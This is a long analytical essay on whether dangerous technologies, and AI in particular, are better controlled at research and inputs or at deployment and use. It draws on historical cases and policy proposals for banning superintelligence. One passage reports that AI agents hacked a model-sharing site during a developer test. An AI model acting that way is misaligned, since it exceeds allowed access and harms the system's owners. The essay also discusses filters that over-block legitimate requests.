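# Upstream and downstream control of dangerous technologies: the historical record and what it implies for AI

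## What upstream and downstream mean, and how to judge success

Many technologies that bring large benefits can also do serious harm, and societies have tried to limit that harm at different stages. An *upstream control* is a rule or restraint on research or on inputs, such as materials and equipment, before the product exists. For example, governments have restricted who may hold enriched uranium, and biologists have agreed among themselves to stop certain experiments. A *downstream control* is a rule or defence that applies when people release or use the product, or when it does harm. Speed limits and seat belts are examples.

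Artificial intelligence has revived an old argument about whether upstream or downstream control works better. Governments can restrict the chips that developers need to train AI models, or leave development alone and regulate what people do with the finished models. Four earlier episodes offer evidence: the rules for recombinant DNA (DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms), the control of nuclear materials, the treaty against chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs (industrial gases that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere), and the dispute over gain-of-function research, in which scientists give pathogens new or stronger properties.

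### The chain from research to harm

Between a discovery and an injury lie several steps, and people already put up with controls at every one of them.

| Stage | What happens | An everyday control |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Someone works out how to do a new thing | An ethics committee must approve a study on people before it begins |
| Inputs | Makers gather materials, equipment and skills | Pharmacies limit sales of a cold remedy that criminals can turn into methamphetamine |
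| Development | Engineers turn the idea into a working design | A carmaker crashes prototypes before it settles the design |
| Production | Factories make the thing in quantity | Inspectors check hygiene in a food factory |
| Release | The product reaches its users | A pharmacist hands over a strong painkiller only on prescription |
| Use | People put it to work, well or badly | Police enforce a speed limit |
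| Harm | Something goes wrong | An airbag opens and an ambulance comes |

Development and production fall in the middle and are hard to classify, and what counts as upstream depends on the harm being considered. Enriched uranium is a finished product for the company that sells it and an input for someone building a bomb. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sets out a similar chain for AI and advises choosing a particular use or harm first, then working out the other steps from there, which settles most disagreements about labels.

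They also divide the last stage in two. Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to write convincing scam emails to a company's staff. The initial harm comes when one of the emails gets him into the company's systems, and the wider impact comes when he sells what he finds there. Staff training can prevent the break-in. If it fails, false documents that the company has planted on its servers can still make what he stole harder to sell. Injury researchers divide road safety measures in a similar way, into those that work before, during and after a crash. *A life course approach to injury prevention* places good brakes, driver licensing and speed limits before the crash, and seat belts and airbags during it.

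At the other end of the chain, an input control need not restrict the new technology at all. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) gives the example of an AI system that designs novel toxins. Someone must make the substance before a design can poison anyone, and the export controls connected to the Chemical Weapons Convention largely target that step, restricting the chemicals and their precursors more than the knowledge of what is toxic. For AI itself, LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide for lawmakers, lists seven groups that a rule could target: chip makers, cloud providers, data suppliers, model developers, deployers, platforms and end users.

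### Where a control acts and when it comes

Whether a control is upstream is separate from whether it is early, though people often say "upstream" when they mean "early". A government can act upstream but late, by limiting a raw material fifty years after the products made from it went on sale, or downstream but early, by making a new medicine prescription-only on the first day a pharmacy stocks it. The literature is partly responsible for the confusion. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (Liebert and Schmidt, 2010) points out that David Collingridge, whose account of the timing problem almost everyone cites, was not very specific about what "early" and "late" meant. A workable definition is that a control is early if it comes before the technology has spread widely, and late if it comes after.

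| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| **Upstream** | Recombinant DNA; nuclear fuel cycle; gain-of-function research | CFCs |
| **Downstream** | Prescription rules for a new medicine | Speed limits on roads already full of cars |

- Recombinant DNA: biologists paused some experiments in the mid-1970s and, as Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* recounts, US guidelines followed in June 1976, before any product reached the market.
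- The nuclear fuel cycle (the steps that turn uranium ore into reactor fuel and then handle the spent fuel): the US government took a legal monopoly on fissionable material after the Second World War, which was early for nuclear power and late for the bomb.
- CFCs: the 1987 treaty capped production, more than half a century after the gases went on sale.
- Gain-of-function research: the US government paused funding while few laboratories did the disputed work, though after the first experiments.

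The grid lists the CFC treaty as upstream because it capped production of CFCs, which were an input to refrigerators and spray cans. If the gas itself counts as the product, the treaty belongs in the middle of the chain, but it was not early under either classification. None of the four histories belongs wholly in the grid's downstream row, so they test upstream control more directly than downstream control.

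### Collingridge's dilemma

Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, is best known for an argument in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young enough to control, he argued, people know too little about its harmful effects to justify controlling it, and by the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

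His example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed the design or use of cars, but no one could have foreseen the air pollution, the lead in the petrol or the effect on social life. Today everyone knows the effects, but change is very hard. The philosopher Marvin Croy sets this out as a formal dilemma in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996). Either society tries to predict the consequences and fails because prediction is unreliable (the "prediction horn"), or it reacts as they appear and fails because the technology has become rigid (the "control horn"). The rigidity comes from what Collingridge called entrenchment, in which technologies come to depend on one another, so that changing one means changing many.

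Besides entrenchment, late control faces opposition from businesses and workers who have acquired a stake in the product. It may also come too late to prevent some of the harm. According to the European Environment Agency, the delay between exposure and injury from CFCs and asbestos was so long that decades of damage could no longer be prevented by the time anyone acted.

In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the environmental lawyer Edward Parson checked Collingridge's dilemma against several decades of regulation and found a real tension, but a much weaker one than Collingridge's wording suggests. New technologies often cause harm in familiar ways. A novel engine still burns fuel and emits familiar pollutants, and even disruptive innovation, as Parson puts it, "does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements". Most of the hard cases in his survey, such as CFCs, involved something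 already in large-scale use when scientists discovered a new mechanism by which it caused harm. When the danger lies in an experiment no one has done before, knowledge is about as poor as it can be, but control can be strong because public funders can attach conditions or withdraw the money, and the researchers belong to a small, close community.

Collingridge did not think his dilemma was hopeless, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues against those who cite him as a pessimist. His main remedy was *corrigibility*, meaning that society should prefer decisions whose mistakes it can discover quickly and undo cheaply. Genus and Stirling add that he also gave advice that his admirers tend to skip, such as keeping several technical options open and favouring many small units over a few very large ones.

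Croy raises a good objection to the remedy. Corrigibility costs money, and someone has to decide how much of it to buy. If nobody in 1908 could foresee smog, nobody could have priced the monitoring of it. Complete ignorance gives no reason to prefer the flexible path, and one might as well choose at random. Croy answers that ignorance is not usually complete. The electric car of 1990 was a new technology of a sort, but people could forecast its consequences far better than their great-grandparents could forecast those of the petrol car. Most technologies fall between complete ignorance and full knowledge, where it makes sense to talk about probabilities, however rough.

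### A rule for acting early

Given rough probabilities, we can treat the dilemma as a comparison of costs. Let $p$ be the probability that the danger is real and $H$ the harm it would do without control. Early control costs $K_E$ and prevents a share $a_E$ of the harm, while late control costs $K_L$ and prevents a share $a_L$.

Society pays $K_E$ whether or not the danger is real, and a fraction of the harm still gets through, so the expected loss from acting early is $K_E + p(1-a_E)H$. If society waits and the danger proves imaginary, it pays nothing. If the danger proves real, it pays for the late control and suffers whatever that control fails to stop, so the expected loss from waiting is $p[K_L + (1-a_L)H]$. Acting early is the better bet when its expected loss is lower, which simplifies to:

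$$K_E < p\,[(a_E - a_L)H + K_L]$$

As an invented example in arbitrary units, suppose the chance of danger is 5% ($p = 0.05$) and the harm is $H = 1000$. An early control costs 10 and averts 80% of the harm, while a late control costs 100. If the late control would avert only half the harm, the right-hand side is $0.05 \times (300 + 100) = 20$. That exceeds the early control's cost of 10, so acting early is better. If the late control would avert 78% of the harm, the right-hand side is $0.05 \times (20 + 100) = 6$, and waiting is better. The two options break even when the late control averts 70%.

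The danger was equally likely and equally large in both versions. Two people can therefore agree about how bad a technology might be and still disagree about when to act, because one expects late control to work nearly as well as early control and the other does not. This expectation also affects how much evidence of danger they should require before acting early. Early action is worthwhile once the probability of danger passes 2.5% with the weak late control, or about 8.3% with the strong one. Historical cases in which people acted late can help us judge how well late control works.

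In these terms, the prediction horn is uncertainty about $p$, together with the risk that $a_E$ is low because people designed the control before they understood the harm. The control horn is a high $K_L$ and a low $a_L$. Collingridge would have disliked this translation, because he held that people make decisions about new technologies under ignorance, where no one can calculate an expected gain. The inequality still helps locate a disagreement, even for someone who half agrees with him. Political pressure may well make official estimates of $p$ too low. Parson cites work by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters on fisheries and similar resources, which found that such pressure pushes people to resolve uncertainty optimistically, in favour of heavier exploitation.

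A bigger simplification is to assume that the truth about the danger arrives in time, and without anyone having to scale up the technology to learn it. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by waiting from learning by doing, in which the evidence comes from scaling up. In their model, a firm decides in each period how far to scale the technology, and it can never scale back. The firm may know more than the regulator and may care less about harm to others. The regulator can impose an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on growth in each period that it adjusts as evidence comes in. They prove that this policy gives the best guaranteed result, whatever the firm privately learns, and that it is the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would never later have reason to replace. Part of the intuition is that a firm that chooses to go slower than the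 cap keeps the option of stopping if bad news arrives. An adaptive speed limit is therefore a middle course between acting early and waiting, at least where the regulator can enforce the cap, as the model assumes it can.

Permanence can be a reason either to wait or to act early. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, observes that a power company cannot recover the money it spends on cleaning its smoke if the smoke turns out to be harmless, which is a reason to wait. Greenhouse gases already in the air take many years to clear, which is a reason to act now. In his simplest model, the more uncertain future damage is, the further the level of damage that justifies action rises above the ordinary cost-benefit threshold. Climate economists have since tended towards the opposite conclusion about climate change. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and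 Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best when people learn fast and the climate changes slowly, but early action is better when learning is slow and the climate may tip fast, and realistic calibrations typically favour early action. Neither conclusion automatically applies to another technology, because the right timing depends on how fast the evidence will come and how much of the damage will be permanent.

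### Four tests of success

A control "worked" can mean at least four things: that people complied with it, that the harm stayed small, that the control was the reason it stayed small, or that the control's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A control can succeed in one of these senses but not in others.

Compliance is usually the easiest to check, though not always easy. LawAI points out that officials can observe a chip shipment crossing a border but mostly cannot observe a company's internal safety practices. Even full compliance can fail to help, or can do harm. When some physics journals held back papers on nuclear fission around 1940, Soviet physicists noticed that the papers had stopped appearing and took this as confirmation that a bomb was possible.

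The obvious measure of harm averted is the harm people expected minus the harm that occurred. This works well for frequent accidents but badly for rare catastrophes. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is about a 74% chance that it won't happen in thirty years, even with no control. Parson acknowledges this problem in his own list of successes. Civil aviation has a steady supply of minor failures, so there is a good deal of evidence for its safety record. No catastrophe followed the early recombinant DNA experiments, but he allows that this may reflect either careful management or luck.

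The next test is to compare the outcome with what would have happened with no control at all. Pedestrian deaths in the United Kingdom have fallen far below their peak, and Bernardi and colleagues credit speed limits and safety campaigns with part of the fall, but pedestrians also became more careful. A control achieves even less if the dangerous activity moves elsewhere, which LawAI warns is likely when entry is cheap and a rule binds only established firms. This is the hardest test, and the decision rule depends on it because $a_E$ and $a_L$ are shares of the harm that would have happened without the control.

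Judging a control means counting the money it takes, the delay it causes, and the good work it prevents. Anderljung and Hazell call the balance between misuse stopped and legitimate use lost the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. In one of their examples, the content filter on DALL-E 2, an image generator, blocked a request for a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. Other losses are more serious. According to Issues in Science and Technology, postwar nuclear secrecy cut off legitimate research and blocked responsible private investment. Experiments that never took place leave no record, so they are easy to overlook, as are the disasters a control prevents.

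The inequality also adds the two costs together, even though they fall on different people. LawAI notes that developers initially pay for preventive rules and usually pass the expense on to their customers, whereas victims bear the losses from waiting and must then seek compensation through courts that may be slow.

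## The case for acting at research and inputs

People who favour upstream control believe that society has the most power over a dangerous technology before anyone has built it, and that with the worst technologies there may be no second chance. The computer scientist Bill Joy did not think people could shield themselves from some of the technologies he saw coming. In a 2000 essay, he wrote that "the only realistic alternative I see is relinquishment", by which he meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous.

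Today the argument is mostly about *superintelligence*, AI that would outperform people at every relevant mental task. In December 2025 Connor Leahy, then chief executive of the AI safety company Conjecture, warned the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics that once an AI is good enough to make better AIs, "it might already be too late" (*Evidence*, 2025). Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, thinks governments can still step back, but that "the window to act is narrow, and it is closing".

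### From "early" to "upstream"

Nobody can take back published knowledge. *Differential Technology Development* gives the example of Pyotr Ufimtsev, who worked in the Soviet Union in the 1960s on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no use for the work and let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and drew on it for the stealth bomber, and by then no Soviet rule could have stopped them. The US government had a similar problem in the 1990s, when it tried to restrict exports of strong encryption and found that code crosses borders easily.

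Early in a technology's development, few people can do the work, so few have to agree to stop. Sandberg uses the *unilateralist's curse* to explain why the number of groups matters. Suppose a project would be a mistake, and each group able to attempt it has a 5% chance of misjudging this and going ahead. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 23% with five independent groups and 92% with fifty. Pooling information lowers these odds, but it is easier for five groups than for fifty.

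A technology often becomes harder to restrict once companies invest in producing it at scale. Each time the world's total output of solar panels doubled, the price per panel fell by about 20%, and many other products follow a similar curve. After ten doublings, the price is about a tenth of what it was, and the product has customers, workers and investors who will defend it. In Leahy's opinion, AI companies are spending so fast partly to finish before legislators react. Slowing production can have the opposite effect. Nuclear power got cheaper as utilities built more of it until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition slowed construction. Engineers then had fewer chances to learn how to build plants cheaply, so the plants stayed expensive and were easier to refuse.

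The last step concerns harms that allow no second attempt. In the decision rule, a late control against such a harm averts nothing, so $a_L = 0$, and nobody pays for it, so $K_L = 0$ as well. The rule shrinks to:

$$K_E < p\,a_E H$$

With the earlier invented numbers, acting early is worthwhile once the probability of danger passes 1.25%, which is half the threshold for the weak late control. The size of the harm matters much more. If $H$ were 100,000 instead of 1000, the threshold would be about one in 8,000. Critics reasonably worry that a large enough harm can justify acting on almost any suspicion, especially without good evidence that the early control would work.

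The arguments so far mainly support acting early. A further reason to act upstream is that harm can occur before release, when rules about finished products do not yet apply. A dangerous pathogen can escape from the laboratory that made it. Aguirre (2026) notes in *Statement* that AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test run by OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Aguirre, who heads the non-profit Future of Life Institute, therefore wants to require companies to get one licence before developing a system and another before releasing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, argued in TIME in 2023 that a laboratory might cross a critical threshold without noticing.

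Upstream control takes three main forms, and they rest on different assumptions.

| Form | What people do | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Forgoing a line of research | Agree not to pursue it, or forbid it | People can describe the forbidden work in advance, and nearly everyone able to do it stops |
| Rationing an input | Limit who can obtain something the work needs | Every route needs the input, and few suppliers control it |
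| Changing the order of discovery | Speed up protective technologies and delay dangerous ones | People can tell which is which in advance, and the protection works |

### Forgoing superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support, according to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that the proposal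 was not another temporary pause like the six-month one requested in a 2023 open letter.

Leahy asked Canada to recognise superintelligence as an extinction risk, begin negotiating an international ban, and prevent its development at home. His colleague Gabriel Alfour described to the House of Commons committee how a ban could leave most of AI alone. Governments would prohibit programmes to build superintelligence and would regulate its *precursors*, the things a developer needs in order to build it. Some precursors are dual-use, such as data centres and hacking ability, and Alfour thought these needed international agreements so that no country bore the burden alone. Others have little use outside AI research, and he gave the example of a system that advances AI research with no human oversight.

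More calls followed in 2026. Miotti proposed a treaty in June and urged governments in September not to wait for "another warning shot" (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*). A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, proposed that the United Kingdom first ban superintelligence domestically and then build a coalition. Canadian parliamentarians have signed ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, calling on Canada to negotiate a "trust but verify" ban. These calls are not all independent, since Miotti founded ControlAI, Alfour helped to found it, and Leahy had become its US director by April 2026. Still, Miotti counts more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers who have warned of an extinction-level threat and called for binding limits.

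Many people who share the worry ask for less than a ban. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and five co-authors published a plan in July 2026 to spread the arrival of superintelligence over many years, perhaps a decade, instead of one. He told Axios' *First look* (2026) that delay gives society more time to prepare. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a petition led by online video creators, asks for a slowdown. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which 22 leaders and ministers signed in September, asks for mandatory testing before deployment and for states to explore a new international institution, but not for a halt.

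A ban needs an agreed definition of what it forbids, and the campaigners' definitions obscure a disagreement. Leahy defined superintelligence as AI that beats all humans at all relevant tasks and can act "beyond human oversight and control". Under that definition, the RUSI commentary is surely right that no state has an interest in building superintelligence. But a government that expects to control its own very capable AI will not think the definition applies to its project. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether AI that capable can be controlled at all, and a treaty's drafters could not settle that by choosing a definition.

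A ban with an exit condition also needs a way to meet the condition. Dean Ball, of the Foundation for American Innovation, asks how anyone could prove superintelligence safe without first building it. The Marketing AI Institute reports that he suspects the ban would end with governments building it themselves in a sanctioned institution, which he considers the worst possible way to build it. Leahy's testimony in the Standing Senate Committee on Transport and Communications' *Evidence* (2026) suggests a reply. He compared AI with nuclear reactors, whose designers must submit a detailed argument that a design is safe before the regulator lets them build it. He added that nobody yet knows how to write such an argument for superintelligence, but that a ban would give researchers a reason to find out. That answers Ball only if researchers can write the argument using theory and weaker systems.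 Otherwise the ban is permanent in practice, and its supporters have to be willing to accept that.

Both Canadian committees raised the problem that other countries might carry on. A member of parliament asked whether Canada would simply fall behind, and a senator compared stopping the work to "squeezing Jell-O", because the companies would move somewhere more permissive. Alfour answered that any country that builds superintelligence endangers itself, so a country loses nothing by staying out of the race. That argument works for governments that already agree about the danger. For the rest, Leahy proposed verification and defensive measures like those states take against weapons of mass destruction. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI in the same September week that the 22 leaders issued their call.

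Leahy's precedents were the 1987 treaties on CFCs and nuclear arms, which are good evidence that rival powers can agree in a tense period. In both cases, though, the product had existed for decades and people had seen its effects. A closer precedent is the 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it the first time since 1868 that a weapon of military interest had been banned before anyone used it in battle. States have largely supported the protocol, although armies have since developed lasers that dazzle people or blind equipment. Interest in the banned weapon seems to have been low, which cannot be assumed of superintelligence.

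### Rationing an input

A government can ration an input without convincing scientists that their work is wrong, but it needs a *chokepoint*, a step that every route to the danger must include and that few actors supply or perform. Nuclear weapons have one because they require rare materials that only large, costly plants can refine. Sandberg regards this as luck. A chain reaction could have been easier to start, and if household ingredients had been enough, controlling materials would have been hopeless.

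Chokepoints can be financial as well as material. In 2006 the US Congress stopped American banks and card companies from processing payments to online gambling sites. Some gamblers found ways round the law, but according to Sandberg it prevented the growth of an online gambling market aimed at Americans. The sites had no good substitute for the banks. Congress had tried something similar in 1996, when it barred federal funds for work that creates or destroys human embryos, but the research continued because private funders and several states paid for it instead.

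Controlling an input also works only while the technology still requires it. Miotti hopes to enforce a treaty partly by controlling AI chips, which very few companies can make. But he expects algorithms to improve and hardware to shrink, and thinks that within a few years building superintelligence could take so few resources that nobody could monitor it. If he is right, rationing chips would work only for a limited time, and his treaty would then have to rely on something else. Someone who expects AI to keep requiring large amounts of hardware can be more relaxed about timing.

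Rationing an input can appeal to people who reject a ban, because approved users can still get the input. But rationing burdens all of those users, including the harmless ones. A ban on a narrow line of research doesn't burden harmless users, provided that someone can define what the ban covers.

### Changing the order of discovery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted in 2002 that anyone could stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least if it needed no rare materials or large factories. He thought people could change the speed and sometimes the order in which technologies arrive. He proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones, and called this strategy "differential technological development". The paper *Differential technological development* quotes his 2019 version, which gives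 special weight to technologies that raise or lower the risk to humanity's survival.

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) divides the technologies worth speeding up into three types. *Safety technologies* change the dangerous thing itself, such as code locks on nuclear weapons. *Defensive technologies* protect people from it without changing it, such as vaccines. *Substitutes* provide the same benefit with less danger, such as solar power in place of coal. To show that the order of invention can matter, Sandberg says there was no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and that if they had come first, they could have prevented the great epidemics that followed Europeans to the Americas.

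The strategy has a political advantage over a ban because one willing funder may be enough to develop a vaccine, whereas preventing a mistake requires every capable group to hold back. The unilateralist's curse becomes a blessing, as Sandberg puts it, because a good project can go ahead even if most potential funders misjudge it. An earlier version of the paper, *Differential technology development* (2022), found that the strategy can still help late in the spread of a harmful technology.

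Acting at research and inputs requires people to predict which technologies will be dangerous and which will be protective. Such predictions can be wrong. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. The professional Soviet censors who passed Ufimtsev's book were looking for military uses and missed one. Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the danger lies in a technology's defining feature. Physicists could tell that a nuclear bomb would be worse than a conventional one long before anyone built it, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024) concludes only that predicting technologies' effects and changing their timing are "sometimes viable".

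A different objection is that slowing science makes people less safe. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a simple model assumes that large organisations have the newest science and use it for protection, while attackers are small organisations that lag $T$ years behind. Let $s$ and $o$ be the rates at which science yields safe and offensive capabilities, and let science grow at a rate $g$ each year. The ratio of safe to offensive capabilities is then:

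$$\frac{s}{o}(1+g)^T$$

Faster science raises this ratio even if most discoveries favour attackers, because the attackers' lag leaves them further behind. With a 20-year lag, doubling growth from 2% to 4% improves the ratio by about 47%. If AI gives small organisations half of the capabilities they would otherwise have to wait for, the same doubling improves the ratio by only about 15%. If AI gives them all of those capabilities immediately, faster science does not improve the ratio.

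The model is a good reason not to slow all of science in the hope of slowing the dangerous part. It is a much weaker argument against Bostrom's strategy of slowing some technologies and speeding up others. It also assumes that large organisations provide the protection, whereas the campaigners against superintelligence think the largest AI companies are the main source of danger. A better ratio does not guarantee a defence against any particular attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defensive technology for this reason, since defences would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction.

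Sandberg accepts this third form of control but has little faith in the first, because he thinks AI is too desirable for people to give up. He thinks the most plausible way to avoid disaster is to develop methods of making AI safe before it becomes very powerful. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* is too pessimistic about defences to rely on them. Alfour wants to prohibit superintelligence and regulate the dual-use inputs that lead to it. People who agree on the principle can also disagree about which technologies to speed up. Some think safe superintelligence should come before engineered pathogens and other dangers because it would protect humanity from them. This is an argument for a "cautious but speedy" approach to superintelligence, a technology Leahy wants to forbid.

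### Does restraint ever last?

Bostrom conjectures that people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology could possibly give them, unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops. He calls this the *technology completion conjecture*. Sandberg reviewed attempts to suppress technologies from margarine to human cloning and found that "None of the bans have been watertight."

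Matthijs Maas, a researcher in law and AI governance, thinks the historical record is more encouraging than people assume. He has collected dozens of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. Countries considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological "death dust" weapons, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Edward Teller's plan for a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, was never carried out. Other cases include nuclear-powered aircraft, French hovertrains and an early Soviet version of the internet.

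These cases are evidence that restraint happens, but not of how often. Because Maas looked for cases of restraint, his list doesn't count the technologies that people feared but built anyway. He argues that there is also a bias in the opposite direction, because historians remember the weapons that exist and forget the plans that were abandoned. Both biases are real, and nobody knows which is larger. He also describes the list as unfinished, with many cases that need more study.

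The other difficulty is that some of the abandoned technologies may not have been very tempting. Cost and doubts about safety helped to end work on the nuclear aircraft. Institutional infighting ended other projects, which makes them weak precedents for forgoing a technology on principle. Sandberg makes a similar point about human reproductive cloning, where most countries' bans appear to have succeeded largely because hardly anyone wanted the technology. The abandoned nuclear weapons programmes are better evidence, since the bomb plainly worked and many governments wanted one. But outside political pressure influenced many of those decisions, and a ban on superintelligence would have to restrain the powers that usually apply such pressure.

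Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, tried to test whether people can resist a tempting technology. He examined three that people took up slowly or not at all: nuclear power, geoengineering to cool the climate, and human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. The value at stake was hundreds of billions of dollars or more. Social norms, backed by regulation, did much to restrain these technologies, and small scientific communities had unusual influence. A norm that depends on a few respected people can evidently collapse quickly. Climate scientists long treated geoengineering research as taboo, but after the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, the number of papers grew more than twentyfold in two years.

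This is stronger evidence than a list of failed projects, but it covers only three cases, which the group chose because people had held back. The group also acknowledges that, although society would have benefited enormously from vaccines arriving two months sooner, Pfizer might have earned little more, so any one actor's incentive may have been closer to ten billion dollars than to a trillion. An AI company, by contrast, can sell what it builds. Maas notes that restraint has tended to come more easily when a technology took a long time to develop with nothing profitable along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it, and that AI had these features weakly or not at all.

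The restraint was also not always wise. The AI Impacts summary treats public support for today's nuclear safety rules as a serious mistake, and thousands of people may have died because challenge trials were used too slowly. By the tests of success set out earlier, people complied with the restraint in these cases, but its benefits may not have outweighed the losses.

How long restraint has to last depends on its purpose. Suppose, as an illustration, that a ban has a 2% chance of collapsing each year. It would then have an 82% chance of surviving a decade and a 13% chance of surviving a century. A decade is about as long as Kokotajlo's group wants to spread out the arrival of superintelligence. Someone who wants to delay a dangerous technique until a vaccine is ready can accept that people will learn the technique eventually. The signatories of the October 2025 statement need their ban to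 last until someone solves a scientific problem that nobody currently knows how to solve.

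## The case for acting at deployment and use

Rival companies and governments would find it hard to maintain a ban until someone solves an open scientific problem. Many people would rather let a technology spread, regulate its use and prepare for the harm. For AI, the best-known defenders of this view are the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025) that the "primary defenses against misuse must be located downstream of models".

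By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity and the internet, which changed society gradually because people and organisations change slowly. They do not mean that it is weak or harmless. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. Their argument about attacks doesn't depend on slow change. A company may take years to reorganise around a new tool, but an attacker can skip that process, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They think safety depends on whether defenders gain as much from a new capability as attackers do.

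### Harm depends on the setting

Suppose a criminal wants an employee's password. He reads her social media profile, asks an AI model for a persuasive email, and uses the password if she falls for it. A marketing department also reads profiles and writes persuasive emails. Nothing in the request to the model distinguishes the two, because only the criminal knows how he will combine the steps. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore rely mainly on email filters, browser warnings and staff training, which already work against human fraudsters. They support training models to refuse harmful requests, but expect refusals to stop only casual attackers.

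Anderljung and Hazell give a formula for their Misuse-Use Tradeoff, which can compare a restriction on the model with a defence at the receiving end. Suppose there are $M$ misuses that each do harm $h$, and $U$ legitimate uses that each do good $b$. A restriction blocks a share $t$ of the misuses and a share $f$ of the legitimate uses. In a simplified version of their formula, the ratio of harm prevented to good lost is:

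$$\frac{M}{U}\times\frac{h}{b}\times\frac{t}{f}$$

Suppose there is one scam for every 1,000 honest emails, and a scam does 50 times as much harm as an honest email does good. A filter inside the AI model blocks 90% of the scams and 5% of the honest emails. The ratio of harm prevented to good lost is $0.001 \times 50 \times (90/5) = 0.9$, so the filter does slightly more harm than good. A filter on the recipient's mail server can also check who sent the message and where its links lead. If it blocks the same share of scams but only 0.5% of honest emails, the ratio is 9.

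This argument fails when each misuse does vastly more harm than each legitimate use does good. At a ratio of a million to one, even the crude filter would score 18,000 on the formula. Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer later controls, but they accept restrictions on AI systems that can design toxins because the harm could be severe and there are too many possible targets to protect.

### Early rules and the people who hold the permits

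Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, collects failed warnings about new technology in Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI*. One was that passing steam trains would stop hens from laying. In his account, governments did better when they regulated effects, such as railway rates and worker safety, rather than the tracks and switches. Predictions that a technology is harmless can also fail. Wheeler wrote that research on human-like AI was not advancing at "the feared apocalyptic pace", but defenders of downstream control now expect rapid progress.

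Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, objects to what policymakers call *anticipatory governance*, or regulating a technology before its problems appear. Experts advising California's governor wrote in a 2025 draft report that regulators missed a chance to secure the internet around 1975. Mueller replied, in a piece for the Internet Governance Project, that there was no such chance. Engineers did not define the Internet protocol until six years later, and nobody had a personal computer or a smartphone. He argued that regulators would have guessed wrong about most of the problems, and that telephone companies would have used the rules to protect their revenue.

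This is a convincing objection to planning decades ahead. But Mueller accepts that people can anticipate problems three or four years in advance, and the campaigners against superintelligence believe the danger may be about that close.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the kind of calculation that would settle such a dispute. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), which criticises waiting for proof of harm, quotes their view that estimating the probability of catastrophe from very advanced AI is "not meaningful", because there are no past cases to calibrate against. They prefer policies that help whichever forecast is right, and argue that a liberal state should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If they are right, nobody can supply the $p$ in the decision rule for acting early, although a government that declines to estimate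 $p$ still has to choose between restricting and waiting.

Restrictions also take useful things away from people who have done nothing wrong. In the 1990s, US restrictions on encryption led to a criminal investigation of a programmer for releasing encryption software. Courts and officials later undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, a senator drafted an upstream control, a bill against publishing any bomb-making instructions on the internet. Congress eventually passed a narrower, downstream rule that applied only to people who knowingly helped a crime.

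Policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI, such as licences and chip export controls, may also create risks. Narayanan and Kapoor call these policies *nonproliferation*. If only a few companies may build the best models, only their staff can study them closely enough to make them safe, and a flaw in one model affects everyone who relies on it. In the 2000s, for example, worms spread widely because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. Mueller's *Rethinking AI Governance* (2025) warns of "extraordinary centralizations of power" that could backfire on the people proposing them.

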